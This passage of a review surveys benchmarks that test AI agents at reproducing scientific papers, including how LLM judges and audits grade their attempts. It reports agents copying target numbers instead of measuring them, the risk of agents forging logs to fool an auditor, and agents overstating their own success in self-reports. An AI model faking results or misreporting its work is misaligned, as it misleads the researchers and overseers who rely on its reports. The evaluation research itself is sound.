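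Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, combine a plan with retrieved code and add a way to stop requirements from getting lost. They argue that agents often produce code that runs but is unfaithful, for example because a generic training loop has replaced the paper's own algorithm. ReproAgent therefore begins by extracting every passage that implies some piece of code and turning it into a numbered requirement. One example comes from a paper on training an agent for a new task without erasing its old skills. The requirement is to add this penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

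(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is one of the model's weights, θ*ᵢ is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ measures how much the old skill depends on that weight. The penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most to the old skill. The record also gives the default value of λ, 10,000, which an agent could easily lose track of by the time it writes the relevant file.

ReproAgent assigns each requirement to a part of the project and then to a particular file. After writing the file, it notes which lines meet the requirement, and a review step marks the requirement as met, missing, in the wrong place, or inconsistent with the paper. Requirements that fail review go back for repair a limited number of times. The system also searches the public code of related papers for conventions the text leaves out, but it is not allowed to look at the paper's own official code.

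Hu and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to see which mattered, using Gemini 3 Flash as the model. The full system scored 39.7% on Code-Dev, compared with 25.6% without the list of requirements and 21.6% without the related code. On a paper about image masks, removing the requirements cut the score from 53.8% to 21.3% because the agent left out comparison methods that the paper names. Removing the related code lowered the overall score more, which supports the complaint that papers omit much of what people need to repeat them. However, an agent that borrows from the code the original team built on is more likely to repeat that team's mistakes, which is a problem when the goal is to check their results.

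ReproAgent scored 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rival system, DeepCode, scored 73.5% with the same model, and PaperCoder scored 45.1%. ReproAgent's lead over DeepCode isn't meaningful, because ReproAgent had only one run per paper and the two systems each did better on ten of the 20 papers. The gap to PaperCoder is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues took that score from earlier work, which may have used another model. The choice of model clearly matters a great deal, since replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 34 points to ReproAgent's score.

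### Why there is no current figure to set beside 21%

Some published comparisons mix up the two versions of the benchmark. Hu and colleagues compare their 73.7% with the 19.8% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in the original scaffold. The 19.8% is an average from the full benchmark, where Execution and Result Match leaves lower the total. On Code Development leaves alone, the same agent scored 35.4%, which makes the gain about 38 points rather than 54.

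The comparison with other scaffolds on Gemini 3 Flash may have the same flaw. Hu and colleagues present that model's scores of 19.3% in the simple scaffold and 30.5% in one called AiScientist as Code-Dev scores, both taken from a 2026 report on AiScientist. It would be odd for a much newer model to score so far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35.4% at writing code, so these may be full PaperBench scores. If so, they are among the few recent ones.

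Developers' own reports do not supply comparable scores. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, which describes the model's safety tests, uses a ten-paper subset called PaperBench-10. Its score cannot be compared with an average over 20 papers because the papers differ so much in difficulty. In the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averages ranged from 5% on one paper to 41% on another.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (September 2026) cited the comparison of 27% with 41% as a dated result and reported finding no later ones. Later results exist for the subset and for Code-Dev, but none gives a reliable current score for the full benchmark. Today's agents would almost certainly beat 21%, given their progress on CORE-Bench and Code-Dev, but the margin is unknown.

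Newer models tested on the same 20 papers may also have seen the original code in training, because the code for almost all of the papers is online. Blocking an agent from visiting those websites during the test doesn't prevent this. Starace and colleagues thought such exposure was unlikely to have affected the models they tested but warned that it could inflate later scores.

### Tests that score the result itself

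Other benchmarks withhold the code but give less weight to how the agent's code looks. *What Papers Don't Tell You* tests agents on 40 papers in three areas of machine learning, all recent enough to reduce the risk that a model saw them in training. It runs the agent's code and the official code, then measures the gap between their results as a percentage of the larger result. If the official bird code gave 79.4% and the agent's code gave 76.9%, the gap would be 2.5/79.4, or about 3%. Code that does not run counts as a result of zero, which makes the gap 100%.

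This measure would give no credit to the plausible but broken programs that do well on Code-Dev. Its weakness is that it uses the official code as the standard, so an agent that follows the paper faithfully loses marks if that code departs from the paper. It also doesn't penalize an agent that reaches a similar accuracy by another method.

*ReplicationBench* (2025) applies the approach to astrophysics. Its 111 expert-written tasks cover 20 peer-reviewed papers. The agent gets the manuscript and a description of the data and computing environment, and must write code that recovers numerical findings such as estimates of physical parameters. The papers had to be highly reproducible and have an author willing to collaborate, so here too the selection favours success. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, no agent tested on the PRBench benchmark reproduced a whole physics paper from start to finish,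 although those tests predate the newest models. The same attempts might have earned respectable scores if the benchmark had given partial credit.

### How an agent matched 158 targets out of 158

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (July 2026), Hans and Bilionis had an agent reimplement four papers three times each, without the original code. Across the twelve runs, the agent recorded 158 targets and matched them all, which seems to show that replication without the code is a solved problem. Each run took between 1.2 and 13.0 hours.

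The papers apply machine learning to physics. Two introduce physics-informed neural networks, which learn solutions that obey a given physical equation. Another presents SINDy, a method for finding the equation that describes a set of measurements, and one presents a statistical method for inferring physical fields from incomplete data. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, had the text and figures of each paper, any data the paper supplied or referred to, and access to a university computing cluster.

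Hans and Bilionis noticed that an agent told simply to replicate a paper often stops halfway, loses track of what remains, or counts a figure copied from the paper as its own result. In their workflow, which is meant to prevent this, the agent first lists the paper's computational claims as targets and writes a rule for judging whether its result matches each one. It then works on one target at a time while a recorder logs every command and the files it produces. Automatic checks reject any output identical to a figure in the paper. They also require a successful run, a link between the code and the passages it implements, and a written comparison with the published result. The replication is complete only when every target has passed and the agent has written a report. If the agent stops sooner, the workflow prompts it to continue, up to ten times.

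These results do not contradict PaperBench, because the agent matched all 158 targets across the twelve runs by its own standards. The agent decided what to reproduce and how close a match had to be, whereas other people wrote PaperBench's requirements in advance and kept them hidden. For one paper, the agent recorded eight targets in two of the runs and 25 in the third, mostly because in the third it counted the panels of a figure separately. The workflow also required the agent to continue until it had matched every target. It could give up on a target and explain why, but the run would then count as incomplete.

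The conditions were easier too. GPT-5.4 is much newer than the models in the PaperBench study, and the cluster had machines with eight powerful GPUs, whereas PaperBench provided one modest GPU. SINDy and physics-informed networks are well-known methods with plenty of public code, and the model had probably seen some of that code in training.

Hans and Bilionis's own follow-up check is better evidence of what the agent achieved. They picked 13 numerical results and checked each one in all three runs, using fixed thresholds based mainly on the accuracy reported in the original papers. The agent's results fell within the threshold in 37 of the 39 comparisons. The agent had recorded the other two as matched, but its solution to the Schrödinger equation had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and its estimate of a coefficient in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was off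 by 16.4% against a limit of 10%.

The result of 37 out of 39 is striking compared with the near-zero Result Match scores of 2025. It suggests that agents can now obtain a paper's results without its code, at least for well-known methods with modest computing needs. Four papers are too few to show how widely this holds. Hans and Bilionis also did not test the agent without their workflow, so it is unclear how much the workflow contributed.

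The repeated runs also varied a good deal, even though their totals were perfect. The error in one coefficient was 7.3% in the first run, 0.14% in the second and 0.014% in the third, and all three counted as matches. For one of the neural-network papers, the three runs agreed on what kind of rule to apply for only five of 11 claims. Some runs required a number to match, while others accepted a similar overall pattern. The verdict from a single run would therefore depend partly on which rule the agent happened to choose.

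## Tests that vary how much code and data the agent receives

Agents get the authors' code in CORE-Bench but not in PaperBench. Comparing their scores on the two benchmarks cannot show how much the code helps, because the benchmarks use different papers and scoring rules, and researchers have mostly tested different models on them. Several newer studies vary what the agent receives and score every attempt the same way. In RECLAIM, the largest of these studies, agents succeeded about twice as often on papers with released code as on papers without it. A test on psychology papers found a similar difference when agents attempted the same papers with and without the code.

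### How RECLAIM works

Salunkhe and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. An agent read each paper, searched for its code, data and trained weights, and managed to verify what was available for 687 of them. Of these, 33% came with all three, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% lacked code but used data that anyone could get. The rest had no experiments or depended on something unavailable. The team then checked 200 papers by hand and kept 100, divided almost equally among three tiers:

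- **Run** (34 papers): the authors released code, data and weights.
- **Retrain** (33 papers): the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model first.
- **Reimplement** (33 papers): the code is missing, so the agent has to write it.

One of the preset targets is 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images, in a run that should take about four minutes on an Nvidia H100 GPU. For 62 papers the agent must come close to a reported number, and for most of the others it must beat a baseline or clear a threshold. If a paper gives no tolerance, a number within 5% of the reported one counts as a match, so the bird classifier could again pass while scoring below the earlier method.

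The agent receives the paper, any supplement, links to whatever the authors released, and the target number. It has to work out from the paper which settings should produce that number, and it gets no ready-made software environment. It gets 8, 32 or 96 hours of H100 time, depending on how much compute the experiment is estimated to need. The team could take that estimate directly from the paper in only 20 of the 100 cases. A language model grades each run from its logs and output files, not from the agent's own report.

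### What the four agents reproduced

The team tested four models in the same simple scaffold, with one attempt per paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7 are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them. Muse Spark 1.2 is a commercial model from Meta. They reproduced these shares of the papers:

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
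| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four together | 23% | 22% | 10% |

Across all four agents, missing code cut the success rate by more than half, while having the trained weights made almost no difference. The best score in each tier fell from 41% to 27% to 15% as authors released less, but only DeepSeek's results follow that pattern, and its drop from 14 of 34 papers to 9 of 33 could easily be chance.

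Weights did not help, even though an agent that has them can skip training. One reason is that agents measured the wrong released artifact in 18 of 136 attempts in the Run tier, compared with 9 of 132 in the Retrain tier. Part of the problem was that, for seven papers, the files released with the model gave a different setting from the one in the paper.

The effect of missing code is harder to measure because each tier contains different papers. Authors who keep their code private may also do more complicated experiments. The Reimplement papers need more computing, about 630 H100-hours in total compared with 143 for the Run papers. They include eight of the 12 papers with the largest budget, and the agents succeeded in only one of 48 attempts at those 12. Without those 12 papers, the success rate is still only 12% or 13% in the Reimplement tier, against 23% in the Run tier and about a quarter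 in the Retrain tier. Computing needs therefore explain little of the gap, although other differences between the papers might explain more.

Equal tiers make the comparison fair, but they give papers without code much more weight than they had at the conference. With its results reweighted to match the conference's mix of papers, DeepSeek would reproduce about 30% of them. That is far below the scores of 90% or more on CORE-Bench, partly because nobody had selected these papers for code that ran easily.

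Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the results are weak evidence of what the best agents of 2026 can do. Each agent had only one attempt per paper, which makes small differences between agents unreliable. All four models are newer than the papers, so some may have been trained on the released code, which would raise scores in the two tiers that have it.

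### Where the attempts went wrong

A language model read the transcripts and assigned each attempt a main outcome. It labelled 372 of the 400:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran a faithful experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released artifact | 38 |
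| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number from the released files | 9 |

(The grader accepted 73 reproductions, one of which has the "wrong artifact" label here.)

The most common mistake was to rebuild a method without checking it. An agent working on the bird paper might write the new training method, train the classifier once, get 71%, and report that the result did not reproduce. A careful person would first test the new code on something easier, for example by checking that it gives the earlier method's 77.0%. Successful agents that had to rebuild part of a method ran such checks before using much GPU time. The two strongest agents skipped them less often than the two weakest, so this problem may fade as models improve. However, the stronger agents measured the wrong artifact at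 least as often as the weaker ones.

In the 76 near misses, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range. The cause could be a subtle error, ordinary variation between training runs, different hardware, or a mistake in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people repeat the experiments on the same machines, so they cannot tell these causes apart. If all 76 had been successes, the overall success rate would have been 37% instead of 18%.

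Attempts rarely failed for lack of computing time. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, and attempts at the 12 papers that needed the most computing used about 6%. As in PaperBench, the agents tended to stop early, so a larger budget would probably not have helped unless they were also made to keep working.

Most successful attempts (58 of 73) ran the authors' main script, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures. Part of this difference comes from the mix of papers, because agents in the Reimplement tier had no such script and failed most often. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that agents should always start from the authors' script.

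### The same papers with and without the code

Giving agents the same paper with and without its code is a cleaner way to measure the code's value. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* describes a preregistered test of this kind, in which the researchers recorded their plan beforehand. They took 16 papers published in *Psychological Science* in 2025, all of which had passed the journal's own reproducibility check by people, and split them into 35 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 attempted each task first with the manuscript and data, and then in a fresh workspace that also contained the authors' code, for a total of 140 runs.

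The tasks contain 762 targets, each a group of values that the paper reports together. A target counts as reproduced only if every value in it matches.

| Agent | Manuscript and data | With the code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.3% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.5% | 73.3% |

Access to the code added 29 percentage points for Claude and 34 for GPT-5.5. Since the papers, data and agents were the same, this is better evidence than RECLAIM's that the code itself makes the difference. Having the code also cut Claude's typical run from 17.7 minutes to 7.2.

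The benefit of having the code depends somewhat on how closely a value must match the paper. In these scores, a value counts as correct if it rounds to the printed figure. Under a stricter rule that ignores rounding, GPT-5.5's score with code falls from 73.3% to 57.4%, while Claude's hardly changes, so the two agents swap places. The scores imply that the code's average benefit is then about 26 points, down from 31. The stricter rule seems unreasonable, though, because for about 55% of the values it requires more precision than the paper gives.

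Even with the code, both agents missed more than a quarter of the targets in papers that people had already reproduced. The causes are not yet known because two human reviewers still have to confirm them. The share of targets reproduced ranged from 30% to 87% by paper, across both agents and conditions. Each agent had only one attempt per task in each condition and could see the published values in the manuscript. The researchers audited the runs for copying but say they cannot rule it out. An agent without the code might have more reason to copy, in which case the test would understate the code's value.

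*From Reproduction to Replication*, by Kim, Wilf and colleagues, introduced AutoExperiment, which makes a finer comparison. AutoExperiment starts with a paper's working code and removes some of the functions, which the agent must rewrite from the paper's description. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, it covers four papers and removes up to five functions at a time. Four papers is a small sample, but this design could show how quickly performance falls as more code is removed.

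### Working from the methods description alone

Kohler and colleagues gave agents even less, withholding both the code and the paper. They wanted to test whether the written account of a social-science study is enough to recover its results, and to keep the agents from copying.

A language model first read each paper and extracted a description of the methods, leaving out all results and conclusions. It also copied the tables and blanked out every number. The agent received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write Python code that filled in the tables. A program then compared each cell with the published value. The team also checked whether the agent had opened forbidden files or typed in numbers without calculating them, and repeated any run in which it found a leak.

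The 48 papers came from economics and political science, and the Institute for Replication had already reproduced all of them with the authors' code. Most of the numbers of interest were regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. More than 80% of the agent's coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original, the usual margin for statistical uncertainty.

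Both figures leave out the 19% of coefficients that the agent did not produce. If these count as failures, about two-thirds of all coefficients fell within the margin. The margin can also be wide enough to accept a result with the opposite sign, which would reverse the finding. If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4, any value from −0.28 to 1.28 passes. By a stricter measure, the best agent's cells were within 2% of the original on average in just over a fifth of the tables, and within 20% in more than 60% of them.

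Another agent compared the new code with the original code to find out why the numbers differed. It attributed the largest share of the differences to incomplete or incorrect descriptions of the analysis in the papers. The second-largest share came from mistakes by the replicating agents, which were much less common among the strongest agents. Most of the rest came from missing data and errors in the extracted descriptions.

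In one paper, for example, the data recorded political parties as numbers that the text did not define. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a test of how strong a statistical relationship is, without naming the version. Claude Code used the default in a Python library, whereas GPT-5.4 worked out the version that the authors' Stata software reports. Both papers were incomplete, but only Claude Code's results suffered noticeably. A count of errors caused by unclear papers therefore depends partly on how well the agent guesses.

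Agents' guesses can also change between attempts. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on 20 papers, the grades of more than 80% of the tables changed by at most one letter, but about half of the individual coefficients differed by a statistically significant amount between runs. A single run may therefore give a fair impression of a table even though any particular number in it is unreliable.

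To check for memorisation, the team tried ten more papers, five from before the models' training data ended and five from after. Performance was slightly better on the newer papers, which is mild evidence against memorisation, but ten papers are too few to be conclusive.

### Twelve answers to one question

*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such gaps can change a result. Agents were asked to reproduce a 2022 astronomy paper about old, metal-poor stars near the centre of the Milky Way. They always recovered its main finding, that these stars are concentrated towards the centre, but had trouble with the size of the group, which the 2022 paper gives as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light-years).

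The paper seemed to leave three choices open: which stars to include, whether to leave out the region close to the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a small bias in the distance measurements. The choice of stars was unclear because the stated selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, but the authors had used 18,000 to 20,000. The researchers listed three options for the stars and two for each of the other choices, giving 12 possible analyses. They fixed the list in advance and ran all 12 before comparing any result with the published value. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one was about 2.70.

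The bias correction was crucial. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds. The data came from the Gaia space telescope, whose parallaxes are slightly too small, so the paper mentions a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.125, adding the correction changes the distance from 8.0 kiloparsecs to 1/0.145, or about 6.9. The agents had read the number, but they did not realise that it belonged in this calculation until they saw from the 12 results how much it mattered.

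Half of the 12 analyses left out a correction that the paper mentions and that an astronomer would probably have applied without being told, which weakens the claim that all 12 were equally reasonable. The full range therefore shows how far an inexperienced reader could go wrong, and experts would presumably disagree less. Still, a matching number is not enough, because an agent that tried several analyses and stopped when it reached 2.70 would appear to have reproduced the paper even if it had no good reason to prefer that analysis.

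To see whether the problem was common, Wang and colleagues examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. In 11, they found at least one point where the paper left a choice to the reader. One paper gives three different numbers of simulations for what seems to be the same test, and does not specify how it divides up the sky. But a paper counted among the 11 even if it had only one unclear choice, whether or not that choice would change the result. Some of the apparent gaps may also have come from errors in converting the papers to text. Their preprint still has blanks where the names and versions of the models should be.

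### When the agent needs new data

All these tests use the original data, but *ReplicatorBench*, released in February 2026, uses 39 claims that human teams had already tested on new data. The new studies found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original for only 20 of the 39 claims, so an agent cannot do well simply by assuming that published claims are true.

The agent first has to search the web for suitable data. The benchmark scores this step only for the 19 studies whose data the human teams had found online, since most of the others needed new experiments with participants. GPT-5 found at least one correct source for 12 of these studies, but every correct source for only three. Only about 7% of the links it returned were correct. The scoring is rather strict because it counts only the human team's sources as correct, and another dataset might have worked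 just as well.

Even if its search fails, the agent then receives the human team's data, plans and runs the analysis, and decides whether the claim held up. GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team in 30 of the 39 cases, o3 in 26, and GPT-5-mini in 19. Always answering "yes" would have matched the team in 20. GPT-5 and o3 scored about 95 out of 100 for running the analysis, so many of their wrong verdicts came from analyses that ran without problems. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

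The study also tested GPT-5 with and without analysis code. Without the code, the agent spent more time exploring the data and wrote better plans, but its final verdicts agreed less often with the human teams' verdicts. Code seems to help even when the data is new, although 39 cases are too few to say by how much.

### Why code helps, and whether it will keep helping

The absolute scores in these studies are hard to compare because RECLAIM often requires an agent to train a model on unfamiliar hardware, whereas a typical run on the psychology papers took about ten minutes. The relative benefit of code is more consistent: agents succeeded about 2.3 times as often with code as without it in RECLAIM, and 1.8 times as often in the psychology test. The RECLAIM figure is closer to what someone checking a conference's papers would see, because the papers' authors chose what to release. The psychology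 figure is a better estimate of what would happen if an author who had withheld code decided to share it. Kohler and colleagues did not test agents with code, so their study gives no such ratio, but it helps explain the others.

Code saves an agent the work of writing a program, and this benefit should shrink as agents become better programmers. Code also records decisions that the paper leaves out, such as which number stands for Democrats. Better agents may guess these decisions correctly more often, but when two choices are equally plausible, programming skill can't reveal which one the authors made. Kohler and colleagues found that the strongest agents made few mistakes of their own and that unclear papers caused most of the remaining problems, which suggests that agents will continue to benefit from having these decisions recorded in code.

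They conclude that the code should be the authoritative record of what researchers did, while the paper explains why. This is nearly the opposite of Raff's view that a paper should contain everything needed to obtain its result. The astronomy example gives Raff some support, since one sentence telling readers to apply the correction before calculating the group's size would have ruled out half of the 12 analyses.

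## How reliably reproduction attempts are graded

Every success rate so far depends on a person or program judging which attempts worked. The grader has to do more than compare the agent's result with the paper's. An agent that reports 79.4% for the bird classifier may have trained it as the paper describes, but it may also have copied the figure from the abstract, found it in a released log file, tested the classifier on only 100 photographs, or trained ten classifiers and reported the best. The grader therefore has to check how the agent got the number.

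Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt. They and others therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person. Judges with published validation figures agree with people fairly well, but it is unclear from those figures whether the judges tend to be too lenient or too strict.

### Three ways to grade an attempt

CORE-Bench grades an agent by comparing its answer with a known value. This is cheap and consistent, and a correct number is good evidence that the agent ran some code if it could not have known the answer. The method fails when the answer key is wrong, as it sometimes was on CORE-Bench, and it is useless when the agent already knows the answer. RECLAIM gives its agents the target value at the start, so a program that only compared numbers would pass an agent that copied the target into its report.

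PaperBench's judge grades against a rubric. For requirements about results, it receives the output from a fresh run of the agent's code, but not the source code. An agent whose program prints 79.4% without computing it would lose marks for its code but might keep the marks for the result.

RECLAIM's grader audits an attempt by tracing the reported number back to the experiment that produced it. The agent may use any faithful method, so departing from the authors' code doesn't lower its grade. It gets no credit for a number that the grader can't trace to an experiment, however close that number is to the target.

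### RECLAIM's audit, step by step

The auditor is Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic. It receives the paper's claim, the target, a list of the files the run left behind, and a scoring guide that Salunkhe and colleagues fixed before grading began. They instruct the auditor to start from a low score and treat the agent's final report as unproven claims. That report lists what the agent ran, what it measured, and which files support each measurement.

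The auditor looks for the command that produced the reported number. For the bird classifier, it would search the logs for a training run followed by a test that gave 79.4%. It then checks whether that experiment matches the target, for example whether the agent used the right photographs, and all of them. If the logs are inconclusive, the auditor can write a short program that recalculates the accuracy from the classifier's saved predictions, but it never retrains the classifier.

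Finally, it gives a score from 0 to 10 and records any violations as low, medium or high in severity. With invented examples for the bird paper, the scale looks like this:

| Score | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Reproduced | The agent trained the classifier as described and measured 79.1% |
| 6–7 | Partial | The agent ran the authors' own script properly but got 74% |
| 2–5 | Not reproduced | The agent trained on a small fraction of the photographs and said so |
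| 1 | Unverifiable | The agent left no sign of having run anything and did not pretend otherwise |
| 0 | Disqualified | The agent copied 79.4% from the abstract and reported it as a measurement |

An ordinary program turns the auditor's findings into the verdict. Any high-severity violation sets the score to zero, whatever score the auditor proposed. Such violations include copying a number from the paper, writing the answer into the code as a constant, and reporting a different measurement from the target. If the auditor proposes a 6 or more but also records that it found no evidence of the code running, the program cuts the score to 1. These rules prevent the auditor from excusing a violation it has noticed, but they don't catch violations it has missed.

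Breaches of this kind led to a score of zero for 55 of the 400 attempts. Of the 73 accepted runs, 52 scored exactly 8, the lowest passing score, which is meant for runs with minor caveats. If only scores of 9 and 10 had counted, the overall success rate would have been 5% instead of 18%. Most of RECLAIM's successes therefore depend on the auditor's judgement that some flaw did not matter.

The audit is also open to tampering, as Salunkhe and colleagues disclose, because agents can write to the folder that holds their command log, and nothing checks whether they have altered the log. An agent that carefully forged a training log might pass. PaperBench handles this better because its results come from a machine the agent never touched. Rerunning the code and then auditing it would guard against both forged logs and answers hidden in the code, but each experiment would have to be run twice.

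### Precision, recall and F1

To test an automated grader, researchers have people grade the same attempts and treat the human verdicts as correct. Precision is the share of the attempts accepted by the grader that people also accept. Recall is the share of the attempts accepted by people that the grader also accepts. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It ranges from 0 to 1, and a low value of either measure pulls it down. Suppose people grade 100 attempts and accept 30 of them, and two automated graders then mark the same 100:

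| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts accepted | 45 | 20 |
| Accepted correctly | 30 | 20 |
| Accepted wrongly | 15 | 0 |
| Rejected wrongly | 0 | 10 |
| Precision | 30/45 = 0.67 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 30/30 = 1.00 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The graders have the same F1, but their errors would affect a journal differently. A third of the lenient grader's acceptances are wrong. The strict grader accepts only good reproductions but rejects ten other good ones, which might lead someone to suspect the papers.

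### Why 0.83 and 0.82 are not the same achievement

Starace and colleagues tested PaperBench's judge on partial reproductions of five papers, some written from scratch and others modified from the papers' original code. People had marked every requirement in each paper's rubric. Measured against those marks, OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge used in the main experiments, reached an F1 of 0.83. The larger o1 reached 0.84 at more than twelve times the cost, GPT-4o reached 0.73, and random guessing scored 0.49.

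Salunkhe and colleagues tested their auditor on the 396 of 400 runs that started. Three people split the runs and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 was 0.82 for judging whether a run had reproduced the result.

Salunkhe and colleagues set the two figures side by side, but the figures measure different tasks. PaperBench's judge decides whether a submission meets one small requirement out of dozens or hundreds. RECLAIM's auditor gives a verdict on a whole attempt, which requires combining evidence from many files. Guessing would also score differently on the two tasks. If the human graders accepted about as many runs as the auditor did, a coin toss on RECLAIM would have a precision of 18% and a recall of 50%, for an F1 of only 0.27. On that basis, RECLAIM's 0.82 is the more impressive figure, and it also rests on far more papers.

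Salunkhe and colleagues do not report precision and recall separately, so the F1 score of 0.82 does not show how often the auditor wrongly accepted or rejected runs. F1 equals twice the number of runs that both the auditor and the people accepted, divided by the number the auditor accepted plus the number the people accepted. The auditor accepted 73 runs, so the people must have accepted somewhere between 51 and 105. If they accepted 51, about 22 of the auditor's acceptances (30%) were wrong. If they accepted 105, the auditor made no wrong acceptances but rejected about 32 good runs. By the human standard, the four agents' overall success rate could be anything from 13% to 26%. Across this range, the auditor disagreed with people on no more than about 8% of the runs.

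Some of those disagreements may have been mistakes by the human grader. Only one person graded each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

Even random grading errors on PaperBench would raise an agent's score when it fails most requirements, because the judge has more chances to pass a failed requirement than to reject one that was met. If an agent meets 10 of 100 equally weighted requirements and the judge is wrong 17% of the time, which matches its overall accuracy of 83%, the judge would pass about eight of the ten requirements that the agent met and about 15 of the 90 that it did not. The agent would score roughly 23% instead of 10%.

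The real distortion is probably smaller, and it must vary by type of requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.7% on requirements about results, so the judge cannot have wrongly passed many of those, and the finding that agents of that period reproduced almost no results still holds. The scores for code are less certain, because the judge agreed least with people on those requirements. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite similar evidence from *Verifying the Verifiers*, a 2026 study by Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott, which suggests that judges are better at checking whether an experiment ran than whether it was the right experiment. The study's automated checkers caught nearly all the failed executions that the researchers had planted when they had the logs, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code.

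The PaperBench judge can also give the same submission different marks on different occasions. Starace and colleagues left it to others to test the judge on submissions designed to fool it. Such testing matters more as agents become more capable, because an agent under pressure to succeed may find weaknesses in the judge that an honest but clumsy attempt would not expose.

### Judges and agents with the same blind spots

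A judge might also fail because it resembles the agent. In the astronomy example, agents read about a correction to the distance measurements but did not work out where it applied. A judge built on the same model might misread the paragraph in the same way and approve the analysis. The judge could make this mistake without favouring the agent, and a careful audit trail would not expose it, because the agent did run the experiment it described.

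Research on other tasks suggests the concern is reasonable. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim et al., 2025) shows that models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. They also cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine model judges made the same errors so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes, and evidence that models favour their own writing. These findings imply that adding more judges of the same kind gives little protection against grading errors.

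It is unknown whether models favour their own or related models' work when they grade reproductions, because neither validation study measured this. Salunkhe and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of the problem by using a Claude model as the auditor and no Claude models among their four agents. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so this does not guarantee that the auditor is independent of the agents. On PaperBench, o3-mini graded attempts by six models, including itself and other OpenAI models. It gave its own attempts an average of 2.6%, the lowest of the six, and gave Claude the highest. Those scores make strong favouritism unlikely, but differences in the models' ability could hide a milder bias.

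A direct test would be fairly easy because RECLAIM's runs are public and people have already graded them. A DeepSeek model and a Qwen model could each audit all the runs. If each model wrongly accepted more of its own family's runs than the other model did, that would be good evidence that models from the same family miss the same errors.

The choice of judge can matter a great deal when the criteria are loose. Salunkhe and colleagues cite AI-Researcher, a system that writes papers. Its developers had models compare its papers with human originals, and the share rated comparable ranged from 14% to 82% depending on the judging model. Reproduction judges should vary less, because whether a run produced a stated number is less vague than overall quality. The example is still a good reason to fix targets and tolerances in advance, so that the judge has less to decide.

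### What agents claim about their own work

Even an imperfect judge is better than relying on the agent's own report. RECLAIM's agents end each run by labeling it reproduced, partial, not reproduced, or could not run. They claimed 128 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73.

| Agent | Claimed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |
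| All four | 128 | 73 |

The agents and the auditor disagreed more than the totals suggest, because the agents did not claim success on all 73 runs that the auditor confirmed. DeepSeek had at least eight confirmed runs that it had not claimed. The auditor therefore confirmed at most 65 of the 128 claims (10 by MiniMax, 19 by DeepSeek and 36 by the other two) and rejected at least 63. Even if the auditor was as strict as its F1 allows, it wrongly rejected only about 32 runs, so at least 31 of the agents' claims were also false by the human graders' standard. Used as a grading method, the agents' claims would have an F1 of at most 0.65 against the auditor's verdicts.

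Ranking the agents by their own claims of success would also have put MiniMax well ahead of DeepSeek, although MiniMax had the fewest confirmed reproductions and DeepSeek the most. MiniMax claimed too many successes and DeepSeek too few, so no single correction for overconfidence would fix the ranking. DeepSeek's low count may partly reflect caution, since it could describe a borderline success as partial. Some of its claims may also be missing, because 41 of the 400 attempts across all four agents have no readable self-assessment.

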